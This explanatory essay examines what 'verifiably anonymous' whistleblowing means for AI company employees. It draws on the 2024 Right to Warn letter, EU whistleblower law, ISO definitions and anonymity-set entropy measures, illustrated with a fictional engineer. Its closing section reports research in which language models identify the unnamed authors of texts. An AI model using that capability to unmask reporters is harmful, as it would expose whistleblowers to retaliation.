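# What "verifiably anonymous" reporting means: confidentiality, anonymity, unlinkability and who can verify them

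## The 2024 demand for a "verifiably anonymous" process

A whistleblowing channel is a way for people inside an organisation to raise concerns about it, such as a telephone hotline, a web form, a designated officer or a regulator's intake desk. Many channels let people withhold their names, but the promise of anonymity is hard to check because the sender usually cannot see what the channel's servers record, who reads the report, or what those readers can work out from it. "Verifiably anonymous" reporting is, roughly, reporting in which somebody has better evidence than the promise itself that the sender's identity stays hidden.

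The phrase "verifiably anonymous" became established in AI governance through *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten other current and former employees of AI companies published on 4 June 2024. They asked the companies for a verifiably anonymous process but did not define it. The phrase can be read in several ways, and a channel can satisfy one reading but fail another.

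### Who signed, and what they asked for

Seven of the thirteen signatories gave their names. Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had all left OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Kumar had left Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Neel Nanda still worked there. The other six, four current and two former OpenAI employees, signed as "Anonymous". No current OpenAI employee signed by name, and Nanda was the only current employee of either company who did. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

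The signatories argued that AI companies know much about their systems' risks that outsiders do not, and have only weak obligations to tell governments. That leaves staff among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But broad confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns outside the company, and ordinary whistleblower law helped little because it focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

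They set out four principles. Under principle 1, a company would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with equity that staff have already earned. Under principle 2, it would provide a "verifiably anonymous process for current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns" with its board, regulators, and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Under principle 3, it would support a culture of open criticism while still protecting trade secrets. Under principle 4, it would not retaliate against people who publish risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

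Principle 1 arose from a grievance over OpenAI's exit agreements. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), recounts how Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, which put at risk equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After the news site Vox published an investigation of the agreements in May, OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. The company had therefore begun to concede that point before the letter appeared.

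OpenAI responded to Principle 2 on the day of the letter by noting that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. AIWI records that the hotline had been open since April. Whether it met the signatories' demand depends on what "verifiably anonymous" means.

### How far staff trust the existing channels

The evidence here is thin. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents to an anonymous survey of AI employees either did not know of channels for raising concerns or feared retaliation if they used them. The paper describes and quotes the responses, with figures to follow. One respondent expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent concerns, but would have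 preferred a more structured channel if one had existed.

The remark about subtle consequences also appears in AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page calling on developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, so the two publications probably draw on the same survey and the remark should not be counted twice. AIWI also interviewed current and former insiders at the leading companies, a large share of whom did not know about their employer's internal system or did not understand it. One former insider said that managers were automatically notified when an employee took the company's whistleblowing training. If that is right, an employee there could reveal an interest in reporting before writing a report.

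Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked for their reasons, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. The survey is some evidence that fear for one's career is common, but it provides little evidence about reporting channels because it asked about speaking in front of colleagues, under one's own name. Someone who stays silent in a meeting might trust the hotline completely or might never have heard of it.

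OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in autumn 2026 will not have calmed that fear. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said it fired them for a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information and denied that the firings had to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with two other advocates, Koch (2026) quotes the researchers' denial that they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs.

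### What depends on the definition

In principle 4, the signatories accepted that once there is an adequate process for raising concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, staff should use it first. Until then, they said, staff should remain free to take their concerns to the public.

Whether a channel qualifies therefore decides what a company may fairly ask of its staff. An employee who gives a journalist confidential information about a risk without first trying the company's hotline has broken the bargain only if the hotline qualifies. Accepting a weak channel as adequate puts staff under pressure to use something that may expose them, and takes away their claim to go elsewhere. Rejecting a good one means that confidential material reaches the public unnecessarily, which the signatories said they wanted to avoid.

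The word "verifiably" appears only in principle 2. Principle 4 refers to an "adequate process for anonymously raising concerns", so a company could argue that an anonymous reporting line is adequate even if its anonymity can't be verified. The better reading is that both principles describe the same process, since both list the same three recipients, but the signatories did not say so. They also did not say who would judge whether a process is adequate.

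### Saunders's commentary

Saunders, one of the signatories, wrote in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the principles should let people address concerns without having to trust the company to handle them properly by itself, because "trust is a poor way to relate to any corporation". He conceded that the principles were not fully precise and that anyone putting them into practice would have to work out details. Still, he thought employees and the public should be able to tell whether a company was broadly respecting or violating them.

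That is the closest any signatory's explanation comes to defining "verifiably", though Saunders was writing about all four principles and did not comment on the word. By that test, a company that kept its promise perfectly would still fall short if nobody outside could confirm it.

He illustrated principle 2 with a good and a bad example from an imaginary company, AICorp. In the good example, an employee's concern goes anonymously and simultaneously to every board member, to someone at a regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission if the matter falls within its remit, and to a technically qualified person at a government body that has expertise but no regulatory power. In the bad example, AICorp has a whistleblower phone line to a single director, who can identify the caller and keep an embarrassing concern quiet.

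The phone line has a routing fault, because the director can bury a concern. Sending the report to several recipients at once fixes that. It also has an anonymity fault, because he can recognise the caller. Extra recipients don't fix this, and the caller would be worse off if the whole board could recognise the voice. Even if the director would never pass on a name, the phone line is still a bad example by Saunders's standard, because the caller has to rely on his honour.

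Saunders did not explain how an employee would tell the good channel from the bad. AICorp could announce either one to its staff in identical terms, as an anonymous line to the board, and an employee could not tell from the announcement which one it was. Requiring the anonymity to be verifiable is an attempt to give employees a way to tell.

### The parties to a report

A fictional example helps show who can learn what. Larkfield is an AI developer with 2,000 staff. Mara, an engineer there, is one of forty people who test new models for dangerous capabilities before release. At a meeting of eight people, she hears that Larkfield will ship a model with one of the tests unfinished, and she wants someone with authority to know.

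Mara, who raises the concern, is the *reporter*. The *operator* is whoever runs the reporting channel and its servers. At Larkfield this is an outside vendor, which the company pays to run a web form for such reports. At another company it might be the company itself or a public body. The *recipient* is whoever reads the report and acts on it. At Larkfield that is a small compliance team, but if the company followed principle 2, the board, a regulator and an independent organisation would also be recipients.

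An *observer* is any party trying to learn who reported. The relevant facts about an observer are what it can see and what it already knows. Mara's manager can't see the vendor's servers, but he was in the meeting and remembers who looked unhappy. Larkfield's IT department can see which websites company laptops connect to, and when. An administrator at the vendor can see the network address a report came from but has never heard of Mara. One party can have more than one role. Saunders's director is a recipient, and he also becomes an observer once he tries to identify the voice.

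A *verifier* checks a claim about the channel using evidence that would differ if the claim were false. Mara can't verify that Larkfield's form is anonymous by reading the intranet page that describes it that way, because Larkfield could publish the same sentence above a form that logged every visitor. An auditor who inspects the servers and finds no such logs has the kind of evidence the definition requires, but it holds only as long as the servers stay as the auditor found them.

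### Questions the phrase leaves open

A claim that a channel is anonymous is incomplete unless it names the observer. If Mara sends her report from home and mentions only that a test is unfinished, the vendor's administrator may have no idea who she is. Her manager, reading the same text, can probably narrow the author down to the people who knew about the test. If she quotes a remark from the meeting, he can narrow it to the eight people who were there, including himself. The form's software is the same for both readers.

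Mara may want to hide more than her name. She may not want anyone to connect this report with one she made last year, or to discover that she visited the form at all. But recipients may want to know whether several reports came from the same person. Saunders hoped that the independent organisation would have the credibility to announce that it had received "a number of confidential concerns" and believed the company was behaving irresponsibly on some issue. For the number to mean much, the organisation has to know that five reports came from five people rather than one, and it can't know that if nobody can connect Mara's reports.

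Saunders wanted employees and the public to be able to verify the process. Those two groups have very different access, and neither has an auditor's. If an auditor examines the vendor's servers and publishes a favourable opinion, the auditor has verified something, but Mara now has to trust the auditor as well. That may be a real improvement on Larkfield's word alone, particularly if the auditor does not depend on Larkfield for its income. It is less than Saunders asked for if he meant that employees should be able to check for themselves.

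The last ambiguity is what "verifiably" applies to. Grammatically it modifies "anonymous", so users need to be able to verify that the channel hides them. But the process is for current and former employees, and a regulator who receives an unsigned message about Larkfield will want to know whether it came from one of the 2,000 or from a competitor, a prankster or a journalist seeking a reaction. On this second reading, somebody has confirmed that a verifiably anonymous reporter is an insider, but nobody learns the reporter's name. The letter raises the same problem, since an entry such as "Anonymous, currently OpenAI" contains no proof of employment.

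The two readings can conflict, because evidence that Mara works at Larkfield is also information about Mara. AIWI faced this problem in a survey of staff at leading AI companies that it developed with Coventry University. It tells prospective respondents that the survey is fully anonymous, with "no metadata collection". It also tells them that it will check that they work at these companies by recruiting through particular routes, asking questions that only an insider could answer, and monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. Completion times and navigation patterns need not identify anyone, and AIWI may have meant the promise to cover only identifying data. But employees cannot tell from the two statements what the survey software records.

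## Confidentiality: the identity is known and protected

If Mara signs her report, she is no longer anonymous to the compliance officers who read it, and her safety depends on what they do with her name. They can offer her *confidentiality*, which means that someone knows the reporter's identity and has a duty not to pass it on.

A promise of confidentiality has four parts: who holds the identity, what duty binds them to protect it, who must not learn it, and what the exceptions are. At Larkfield, the holder might be one compliance officer, or the whole team and its lawyers. The duty might come from a statute, a contract or only a page of company policy. Mara's manager presumably must not learn her identity, but the head of her department perhaps may, if he has to approve an investigation. The exceptions might be limited to her consent and a court order, or they might include anything the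 team considers a "need to know". A company that announces "all reports are confidential" has specified none of this, and it could keep its word while a dozen colleagues learn who complained.

Confidentiality depends on how the people who know the name behave, so it can end at any time after the report. An officer can warn a friend in management. Someone can forward an email thread with Mara's original message still at the bottom. A court can order the company to name her, and an officer who obeys has done nothing wrong. A recipient who never had her name cannot disclose it in these ways, although a reader of the report might still recognise her from what she wrote. A channel's good record is evidence only about the people who have held the names so far, and when Larkfield replaces its head of compliance, the successor inherits the old files.

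### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) requires each member state to write this kind of promise into its national law. It also requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel, and governments to designate authorities that take reports made outside the company.

Under Article 16, only the staff whom a company or authority has authorised to handle reports may learn who the reporter is, unless she explicitly agrees to wider disclosure. The same rule covers any other information from which someone could deduce her identity, directly or indirectly. If Larkfield's compliance team sends Mara's manager a summary that omits her name but quotes the remark from the eight-person meeting, the summary may breach Article 16 just as naming her would. Article 16 does not stop the manager from guessing who reported because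 he remembers who looked unhappy, since nobody has disclosed anything to him, but the Directive's ban on retaliation still applies to what he does next.

The main exception is for investigations by national authorities and court proceedings. In these cases, a holder may disclose the reporter's identity if Union or national law imposes a "necessary and proportionate obligation" to do so, for instance to protect the defence rights of the accused. If Mara accuses a manager of hiding a test result, he has a right to a fair trial and to see his file, and he may be unable to answer the accusation without knowing who made it. Mara must be told before her identity is disclosed, unless telling her would jeopardise the investigation or the proceedings.

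The manager might also learn her name through data protection law, which generally lets people ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. A report that accuses him contains such data. In the Directive's recitals, which explain the purpose of its articles, the European Union tells member states to restrict such rights where necessary to prevent "attempts to find out the identity of the reporting persons".

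Companies and authorities must also keep a record of every report, but only for as long as is necessary and proportionate. If Mara phones a recorded line, they may, with her consent, keep the recording or write a transcript. They must let her correct and sign any transcript, and her signature would put her name on the file. Keeping such a file doesn't breach confidentiality, but it means a later leak or court order could expose more. Member states must provide penalties for people and companies that break the duty of confidentiality.

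The European Union did not give anonymous reporting the same standing. Article 6 leaves each member state to decide whether companies and authorities must accept and follow up anonymous reports, except where other Union law already requires it. A company must follow up named reports diligently, but it has the same duty for anonymous ones only if national law imposes it. Article 6 does protect people who report anonymously and are later identified and suffer retaliation. Like anyone else, they must have used a permitted route and had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope.

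### How the Directive applies to the AI Act

*Article 87*, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the EU's AI Act, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the protection of people who make them. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to whistleblowing under the Act, say the protections explicitly cover such reports from 2 August 2026.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) postpones the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but does not change Article 87 or its starting date. As of December 2026, an engineer in a member state who reports a breach of the AI Act can therefore invoke both the confidentiality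 rules and the protection against retaliation, through the national law that implements the Directive.

To be protected, Mara needs at least reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. A company that falls short of the postponed requirements is not yet infringing them. The Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without formally breaking it, but it does not cover practices that are dangerous but lawful, which were a large part of what worried the signatories of the 2024 letter. Mara's report about the unfinished test qualifies only if she reasonably believes that releasing the model in that state would breach the AI Act or another law on the Directive's list. She would still be protected if she made an honest mistake.

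Outside the company, the obvious recipient is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the Act. It opened a reporting channel in November 2025. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The Office voluntarily adopted the Directive's confidentiality standard, which applies to bodies in the member states but not to EU-level ones. AIWI helped draft the channel's policies and thought they looked promising, but added, "We cannot verify these protections in practice".

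For the channel's first eight months, people who used it had to rely mainly on confidentiality. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that the Directive's protection against retaliation did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act before August 2026. Workers outside the EU still rely mainly on confidentiality. AIWI notes that an engineer in California can use the channel but gets no EU protection against retaliation. If one of the three staff members accidentally reveals her name, she will have to rely on American law for protection.

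The Omnibus also gave companies under investigation a right to see the AI Office's file on them. The right does not cover confidential information, but the Council of the European Union's text adds that nothing in it prevents the Office from "disclosing and using information necessary to prove an infringement". That information might include a reporter's name. Under the Article 16 standard, however, a holder may disclose an identity only when the law requires it, and this clause permits disclosure but does not require it. On that reading, the Office would need another legal ground before it named anyone. But the Office adopted the Article 16 standard by choice, so a reporter who relies on this reading is partly relying on the Office's promise.

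### ISO's definitions

*Whistleblowing management systems* (ISO 37002, 2021), a set of voluntary guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization, distinguishes open, confidential and anonymous whistleblowing. In confidential whistleblowing, the recipient knows the whistleblower's identity but does not disclose it "beyond a need to know basis" without consent, unless the law requires it.

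This is close to Article 16 but looser. The definition does not specify who decides who needs to know, and its legal exception contains no test of necessity or proportionality. But ISO defines wrongdoing as any act or omission that can cause harm, including a risk to public safety, so Mara's concern would qualify even if Larkfield had broken no law. ISO also lists disclosure of the whistleblower's identity among the harms organisations should prevent, and it treats a failure to take reasonable care as detrimental conduct, so careless leaks count as well as malicious ones. These are guidelines and carry no penalties of their own.

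ISO's definition of anonymous whistleblowing is less satisfactory. It counts a report as anonymous if it arrives "without the whistleblower disclosing their identity". This covers what the reporter did but not what the recipient can discover, so an organisation can follow the definition exactly and still advertise an anonymous channel whose users it could name. If Mara sends an unsigned message through the vendor's form from her work laptop, her report is anonymous in ISO's sense because she has not disclosed her identity. But Larkfield's IT department can see that her laptop connected to the form at 4:10 that afternoon, and may need only a minute to link the message to her.

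### Who holds the name

Many real arrangements are confidential towards one party and anonymous towards another. Suppose Larkfield's vendor asks Mara for her name and removes it before forwarding her report to the compliance team. The vendor keeps her identity confidential, and she is anonymous to the compliance team as long as the text doesn't identify her. ISO's labels fit this case badly because she gave her name, but not to the recipient.

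On its wording, Article 16 of the Directive would not stop an outside vendor from giving Mara's name to Larkfield's compliance officers. Outside operators must meet the same safeguards as an internal channel, but the article bars disclosure only to people other than the authorised staff who receive or follow up reports, and the compliance officers are authorised staff. Mara therefore depends on the vendor's own promise to keep her name from Larkfield, or on a term in the vendor's contract with Larkfield itself.

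Suppose Mara's report arrives unsigned, and she later agrees to meet one investigator and tells him or her who she is. She then has confidentiality from the investigator and remains anonymous to the rest of the team, as long as the investigator keeps her name out of the case file. That may be hard, because if a reporter in the EU asks for a meeting and consents to a record, the company must keep a complete and accurate one, and the investigator's colleagues may be entitled to read it. Mara would do well to ask about this before she gives her name, because she can't take it back afterwards.

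Someone can also learn a caller's identity without being told it. In Saunders's bad example, the director recognises the caller's voice on the phone line, so she is not anonymous to him. She has confidentiality if he has a duty to keep her identity secret, but not otherwise.

The most misleading arrangement is a promise to "respect a request for anonymity" from a recipient whose form has already stored Mara's email address. This gives her confidentiality rather than anonymity towards the recipient, because anyone with access could look up her address, even if nobody has yet. The recipient is promising to keep her identity from others, including her manager and colleagues. As the word "request" implies, the recipient decides whether to grant it and could later change its mind. A court could also order the recipient to hand over the address.

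### What a recipient can do with a name

One advantage of confidentiality over anonymity is that investigators can follow up more easily. If they know that the report came from Mara, they can call her and ask which test was unfinished, who decided to go ahead, and who else was in the room. Some anonymous channels also allow follow-up, such as the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which includes a secure inbox where reporters can answer questions without giving a name. But the exchange ends if the reporter stops checking the inbox, and each answer could reveal who she is.

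A name also helps a recipient judge whether to believe the report. Mara's account of the tests is more credible once the reader knows she is one of the forty people who run them. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, a separate channel, requires complainants to identify themselves so that the AI Office can assess and handle the complaint properly. The Office still accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to AI providers, so it evidently considers a name useful but not essential.

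A recipient who knows the reporter's identity may also be better able to protect them. An investigator who knows that Mara was at the meeting can leave the quoted remark out of any summary, and can question all forty testers instead of just the eight people who heard it. An investigator who has only the text may not realise which sentence could reveal her identity.

Signing a report can help a reporter whose employer retaliates. Suppose Larkfield dismisses Mara three months after her report and she sues under the European Union's rules. She must establish that she made the report and suffered a detriment. The court then presumes retaliation, and Larkfield must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". The relevant article of the Directive does not expressly require Mara to prove that Larkfield knew she was the reporter. But the Directive defines retaliation as conduct that the report "prompted",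 so if the report was unsigned, Larkfield can argue that it cannot have prompted the dismissal of anyone in particular. Larkfield cannot make that argument if Mara signed the report and the people who dismissed her had seen it.

Her position is worse under any law that requires the employee to prove that the employer knew who had reported. She would have to show that the channel had failed to hide her, and a better-designed channel would leave her with less evidence of that. Wilson and colleagues point out that US whistleblower laws typically also protect an employee whom the employer merely perceives to be a whistleblower. Under those laws, evidence of suspicion may be enough.

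An employer that does not know who reported cannot single her out for it, so having a weaker claim does her no harm. The problem arises when the employer suspects her and she cannot prove it. Mara's manager, for example, suspects her and gives her duller projects, but has never put the suspicion in writing. She suffers the consequences of exposure without the proof that a signed report might have given her. She can improve her position by giving her name to an outside authority, which could later confirm that she reported and when, and in some member states could certify that she qualifies for protection. This would prove that she reported, but not that her manager knew.

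### When the employer holds the name

All these advantages depend on whoever holds the reporter's name using it for the reporter's benefit. Inside a company, the party bound to keep the name confidential is often the one with the most reason to want it. Larkfield pays its compliance officers. If Mara is right about the unfinished test, her report could delay a product, and the executives with the most to lose from the delay may have authority over the people who know who she is.

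AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) raises this problem about OpenAI's policy, which AIWI considers the most comprehensive that any leading AI company has published. OpenAI gave its compliance team a central role in handling reports, but AIWI could not tell from the policy how independent the team is of the legal department, human resources and executives. Only the policy's EU appendix requires consent before identifying information is shared. AIWI also quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, that company lawyers must act in the company's best interest, not the whistleblower's.

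AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. Most whistleblowers report internally, so internal reporters would probably make up most of the retaliation cases even if reporting to a regulator were just as dangerous. The figure therefore doesn't show that reporting to an employer is riskier. Comparing the two routes would also require knowing how many people used each without suffering retaliation.

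The stronger objection is that Mara would have trouble detecting a breach. If a compliance officer mentions her name over lunch, she will not hear it. Months later she may notice that nobody invites her to planning meetings any more, but that could have many explanations. The Directive's penalties deter an officer only to the extent that he expects someone to trace the leak to him.

Confidentiality is therefore easier to justify when the holder is outside the company and gains nothing by exposing the reporter. A regulator has no product launch to protect, though it can still leak, make mistakes or receive a court order. Mara could sign the copy of her report that goes to the AI Office and send Larkfield an unsigned one. Larkfield might still work out that she wrote it if only a few of its staff could have done so.

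## Anonymity: the reporter is one of a group, as seen by a given observer

If Mara leaves her name off the report, her anonymity depends on there being other people who could have written it, rather than on someone keeping her name secret. The more of them there are, and the less she stands out among them, the harder she is to identify.

The best-known definition of anonymity in computer science comes from Pfitzmann and Hansen's *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (version 0.34, August 2010). In its simpler form, a person is anonymous if she is "not identifiable within a set of subjects, the anonymity set". The fuller form says that anonymity "from an attacker's perspective means that the attacker cannot sufficiently identify the subject" within that set. Hansen and Tschofenig (2011) repeated both forms in *Terminology for Talking about Privacy by Data Minimization*,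 a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet.

The *subject* here is the reporter. The *anonymity set* is everyone who, as far as the observer can tell, might have made the report. An observer identifies the reporter by telling her apart from the others in the set, and can do so without seeing a name. For example, if Larkfield has one night technician and an unsigned report describes what happened in the lab at 3 a.m., the set contains only that technician.

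"Attacker" is the glossary's word for an observer. In *The terms of anonymity*, Hansen explains to Bachmann and Bialski that the word doesn't imply that the observation is wrong or unlawful. A compliance officer who idly wonders who wrote a report is an attacker in this sense. "Sufficiently" allows for degrees of certainty. An observer who is 30% sure who wrote a report has learned something, so somebody has to decide what level of certainty is too high.

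### One report and three observers

Suppose Mara reports the unfinished test one afternoon through the vendor's form, using her work laptop. The vendor passes on the text with no name or address.

The board members who read the report don't know who works on testing, so to them any of the 2,000 staff might have written it. Mara's manager also reads it, because the compliance team asks him whether it is true. He knows that, apart from himself, only the forty testers knew about the unfinished test, so his anonymity set has forty members. The network administrator never sees the text, but his logs show that only Mara's laptop connected to the form that afternoon. Once he hears that a report came in, his set has one member.

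Mara's report, sent once through one form, is therefore anonymous to the board, less so to the manager, and not at all to the administrator.

Observers can also combine what they know. Suppose Larkfield's staff had just been told about the form in a training session, and thirty laptops connected to it that afternoon. The administrator has thirty suspects and the manager has forty. If Mara is the only person on both lists, the two men can identify her by comparing them, though neither could have done so alone. Hansen recalls that the cryptographer David Chaum dealt with this problem by assuming a single very powerful observer, reasoning that a system which defeats that observer also defeats all the weaker ones. For a reporting channel, the equivalent is a company that pools its network logs, its managers' memories and whatever the vendor will tell it, so a channel that is anonymous only to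 the compliance team can lose that anonymity once the team asks IT for help.

Colleagues have a small advantage over outsiders because each can rule themselves out. If Mara quotes the remark from the meeting, an outsider with the attendance list has eight suspects, but her manager, who was also there, has seven.

### Anonymity of the channel and anonymity of the report

Through most of their glossary, Pfitzmann and Hansen assume that the attacker learns nothing about the sender from the content of the message. This excludes cases like Hansen's example of a message that reads "I am Marit". Encryption can hide those words from anyone watching the network, but they note that a message's content cannot be hidden from its recipient.

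In whistleblowing, the recipient has to read the message and is often one of the people from whom the reporter wants to hide. So there are two properties to check. *Channel anonymity* means that no name, address or login reaches the recipient. *Report anonymity* means that the content does not point to its author. Mara can have either without the other. If she sends the quoted remark through a flawless channel, she has channel anonymity but not report anonymity. If she emails the board from her own account to say that testing is under-resourced, hundreds of people could have written the text, but the email shows her address.

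The vendor can build channel anonymity, and an auditor can examine how the vendor built it. Neither can do much about report anonymity, because they don't know who at Larkfield knew what. Mara can judge it better, but she can be wrong. She may believe that forty people knew about the unfinished test when her manager had told thirty-two of them that it was complete.

The difficulty came up in a public online discussion in 2024 about the line that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs for reporting breaches of its safety policy. Someone asked what happens when a report would reveal its author or narrow the possible authors to a few people. An Anthropic employee replied that the line uses an outside platform, which staff can reach from their own devices. The employee added that the company could not do much about the "only one person could have made this report" problem beyond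 promising not to retaliate, and asked for suggestions.

That is a fair account of what a channel can do, since changing the form's software would not help the night technician. Outside the channel, Mara can leave out details that few people know, though those details often make a report believable and easy to investigate. Larkfield could also let all 2,000 staff see which tests are finished, so that a report about an unfinished test would not point to anyone in particular. But a company can't share every secret this way, and the secrets it guards most closely are known to the fewest people.

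If people already suspect a reporter, even a perfect channel cannot remove that suspicion. Pfitzmann and Hansen call the difference between what an observer knew before and after an observation the "anonymity delta". If the channel gives the observer no new information, the delta is zero, and the reporter keeps whatever anonymity she had, which may be none. If Mara tells her manager on Monday that she is going to report the test, and the report arrives on Tuesday, he knows who sent it however good the channel is.

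### Measuring anonymity

Counting the members of the set is a crude measure, because it treats them all as equally likely. Mara's manager may have forty suspects and still think that one of them probably did it. In 2002 Andrei Serjantov and George Danezis, and separately Claudia Díaz and colleagues, proposed a measure that takes this into account. They used *entropy*, which the mathematician Claude Shannon had introduced to measure uncertainty:

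H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability that the observer assigns to one member of the set, and the sum is over all members. The result, H, is in bits. If all members are equally likely, each extra bit means a set twice as large. The *effective size* of the set is 2^H, the number of equally likely suspects that would leave the observer just as uncertain.

Suppose first that the manager has no idea which of the forty testers wrote the report. Each has a probability of 1/40, so H is log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits, and the effective size is 40.

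Suppose he remembers Mara objecting in the meeting and thinks there is a 50% chance that it was her. The other 39 testers share the remaining 50%, which gives each about 1.3%. Mara contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits to the sum. The others together contribute 0.5 × log₂ 78, or about 3.1 bits. H is therefore 3.6 bits and the effective size is about 12. Díaz and colleagues divided H by its maximum, which here is 5.3 bits, to get a score between 0 and 1. The manager's suspicion lowers the group's score from 1 to 0.68.

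If the manager has to name one person, he will name Mara, and by his own estimate he has an even chance of being right. The effective size of 12 and the score of 0.68 sound tolerable despite this because entropy is an average over the whole set, and the uncertainty about the other 39 people offsets his strong suspicion of her.

Adding more people makes the average look better still. Suppose word of the unfinished test had spread through the company, so that any of the 2,000 staff might have written the report, but the manager still thinks there is a 50% chance that Mara wrote it. H rises to 6.5 bits and the effective size to 89, more than twice what it was when he suspected nobody in particular, but Mara is no safer. Pfitzmann and Hansen thought entropy might suit the anonymity that a system gives its users as a whole, but they noted that a system can raise the overall figure without limit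 while doing nothing for the "likely suspects".

A worst-case measure depends only on the most likely suspect. The usual one, min-entropy, is −log₂ of the highest probability in the set. If that probability is 50%, the min-entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a set of two equally likely suspects.

| What the manager believes | Entropy | Effective size | Highest probability | Worst-case size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
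| 40 testers, all equally likely | 5.3 bits | 40 | 2.5% | 40 |
| Mara 50%, 39 testers share the rest | 3.6 bits | 12 | 50% | 2 |
| Mara 50%, 1,999 staff share the rest | 6.5 bits | 89 | 50% | 2 |

The worst-case measure is more useful to a reporter deciding whether to use a channel, but she can't tell from it whether she is the worst case. If the manager's main suspect is Mara's colleague Tom, the figures in the second row stay the same. Mara's probability is then 1.3%, and Tom may lose a promotion over a report he didn't write.

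A similar problem arises when a vendor gives an average anonymity set for its whole service. Suppose it handles a thousand reports a year, most of them complaints about expenses or canteen hygiene that hundreds of people could have made. The average will be large even if the few reports about an unreleased model each have only three possible authors, and it would hardly change if each had only one.

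An auditor could not read any of these figures off a server, because the probabilities are the manager's beliefs, and he may never have put numbers on them. The arithmetic is mainly useful for testing a claim. If a company says that its reporters are hidden among 2,000 people, the test is whether any observer has reason to think one of those people is much more likely than the rest to have made a report.

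### Whether a set of two is enough

With two equally likely suspects, the entropy H is 1 bit. The reporter is still anonymous by Pfitzmann and Hansen's simpler definition, because the observer can't tell which of the two it was. By their fuller definition, the answer depends on what counts as "sufficiently" identifying the reporter, which depends on what the observer wants to do. A 50% chance is far too low to convict anyone of a crime, but it is enough for a manager deciding whom to leave out of the next project, who could also leave out both suspects.

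A set of two is also fragile. Suppose the manager has narrowed the field to Mara and Tom. Tom knows he didn't write the report, so Mara isn't anonymous to him. If he tells the manager that he didn't write it and the manager believes him, she is exposed. Mara can't make the same denial without lying. With forty suspects, one believable denial would still leave thirty-nine.

A group of two is too small for someone reporting on her employer to rely on. No group size is enough by itself, because a group of forty with one obvious suspect can protect her less than a group of ten who all seem equally likely to be the reporter.

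### Identifying the author from the text

The manager got to 50% by remembering a meeting, but he might also get there by pasting the report into a large language model and asking who wrote it. Research in 2026 has made this a realistic worry, at least for some reporters.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models one text at a time, with no web access, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing. Their main test used 15,136 unsigned reviews that 3,342 referees had written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviews and their authors' names had never been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right referee for 55% of the reviews. The weakest of the five models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did so for 5%.

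These reviews were critical technical comments by machine-learning researchers who expected to stay anonymous, which makes them a fairly close stand-in for Mara's report. But the result depends heavily on how much the author has published. The models rated their familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 76% of reviews by people it rated 3 and in none by people it rated 0. On the discussion site Reddit, it named the account behind 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% for users with none. It also did better on longer texts, naming the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

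Mara can therefore check her own exposure by asking a model about herself by name, without showing it the report. If she has published papers and argued online for years, she should assume that a model may be able to identify her. If the model has no information about her, this method of identifying her will probably fail. She would have to repeat the check with each new model, and the check doesn't show whether a model could identify her from samples of her writing.

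Larkfield has those samples in years of her emails, chat messages and design documents, and it may also have a short list of suspects. Several experiments suggest how much that helps. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, asked a system built on the older GPT-4.1 to list 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles. The real author was on the list 1.2% of the time when the system had to search the web, and 78% of the time when it had a database of articles by known authors.

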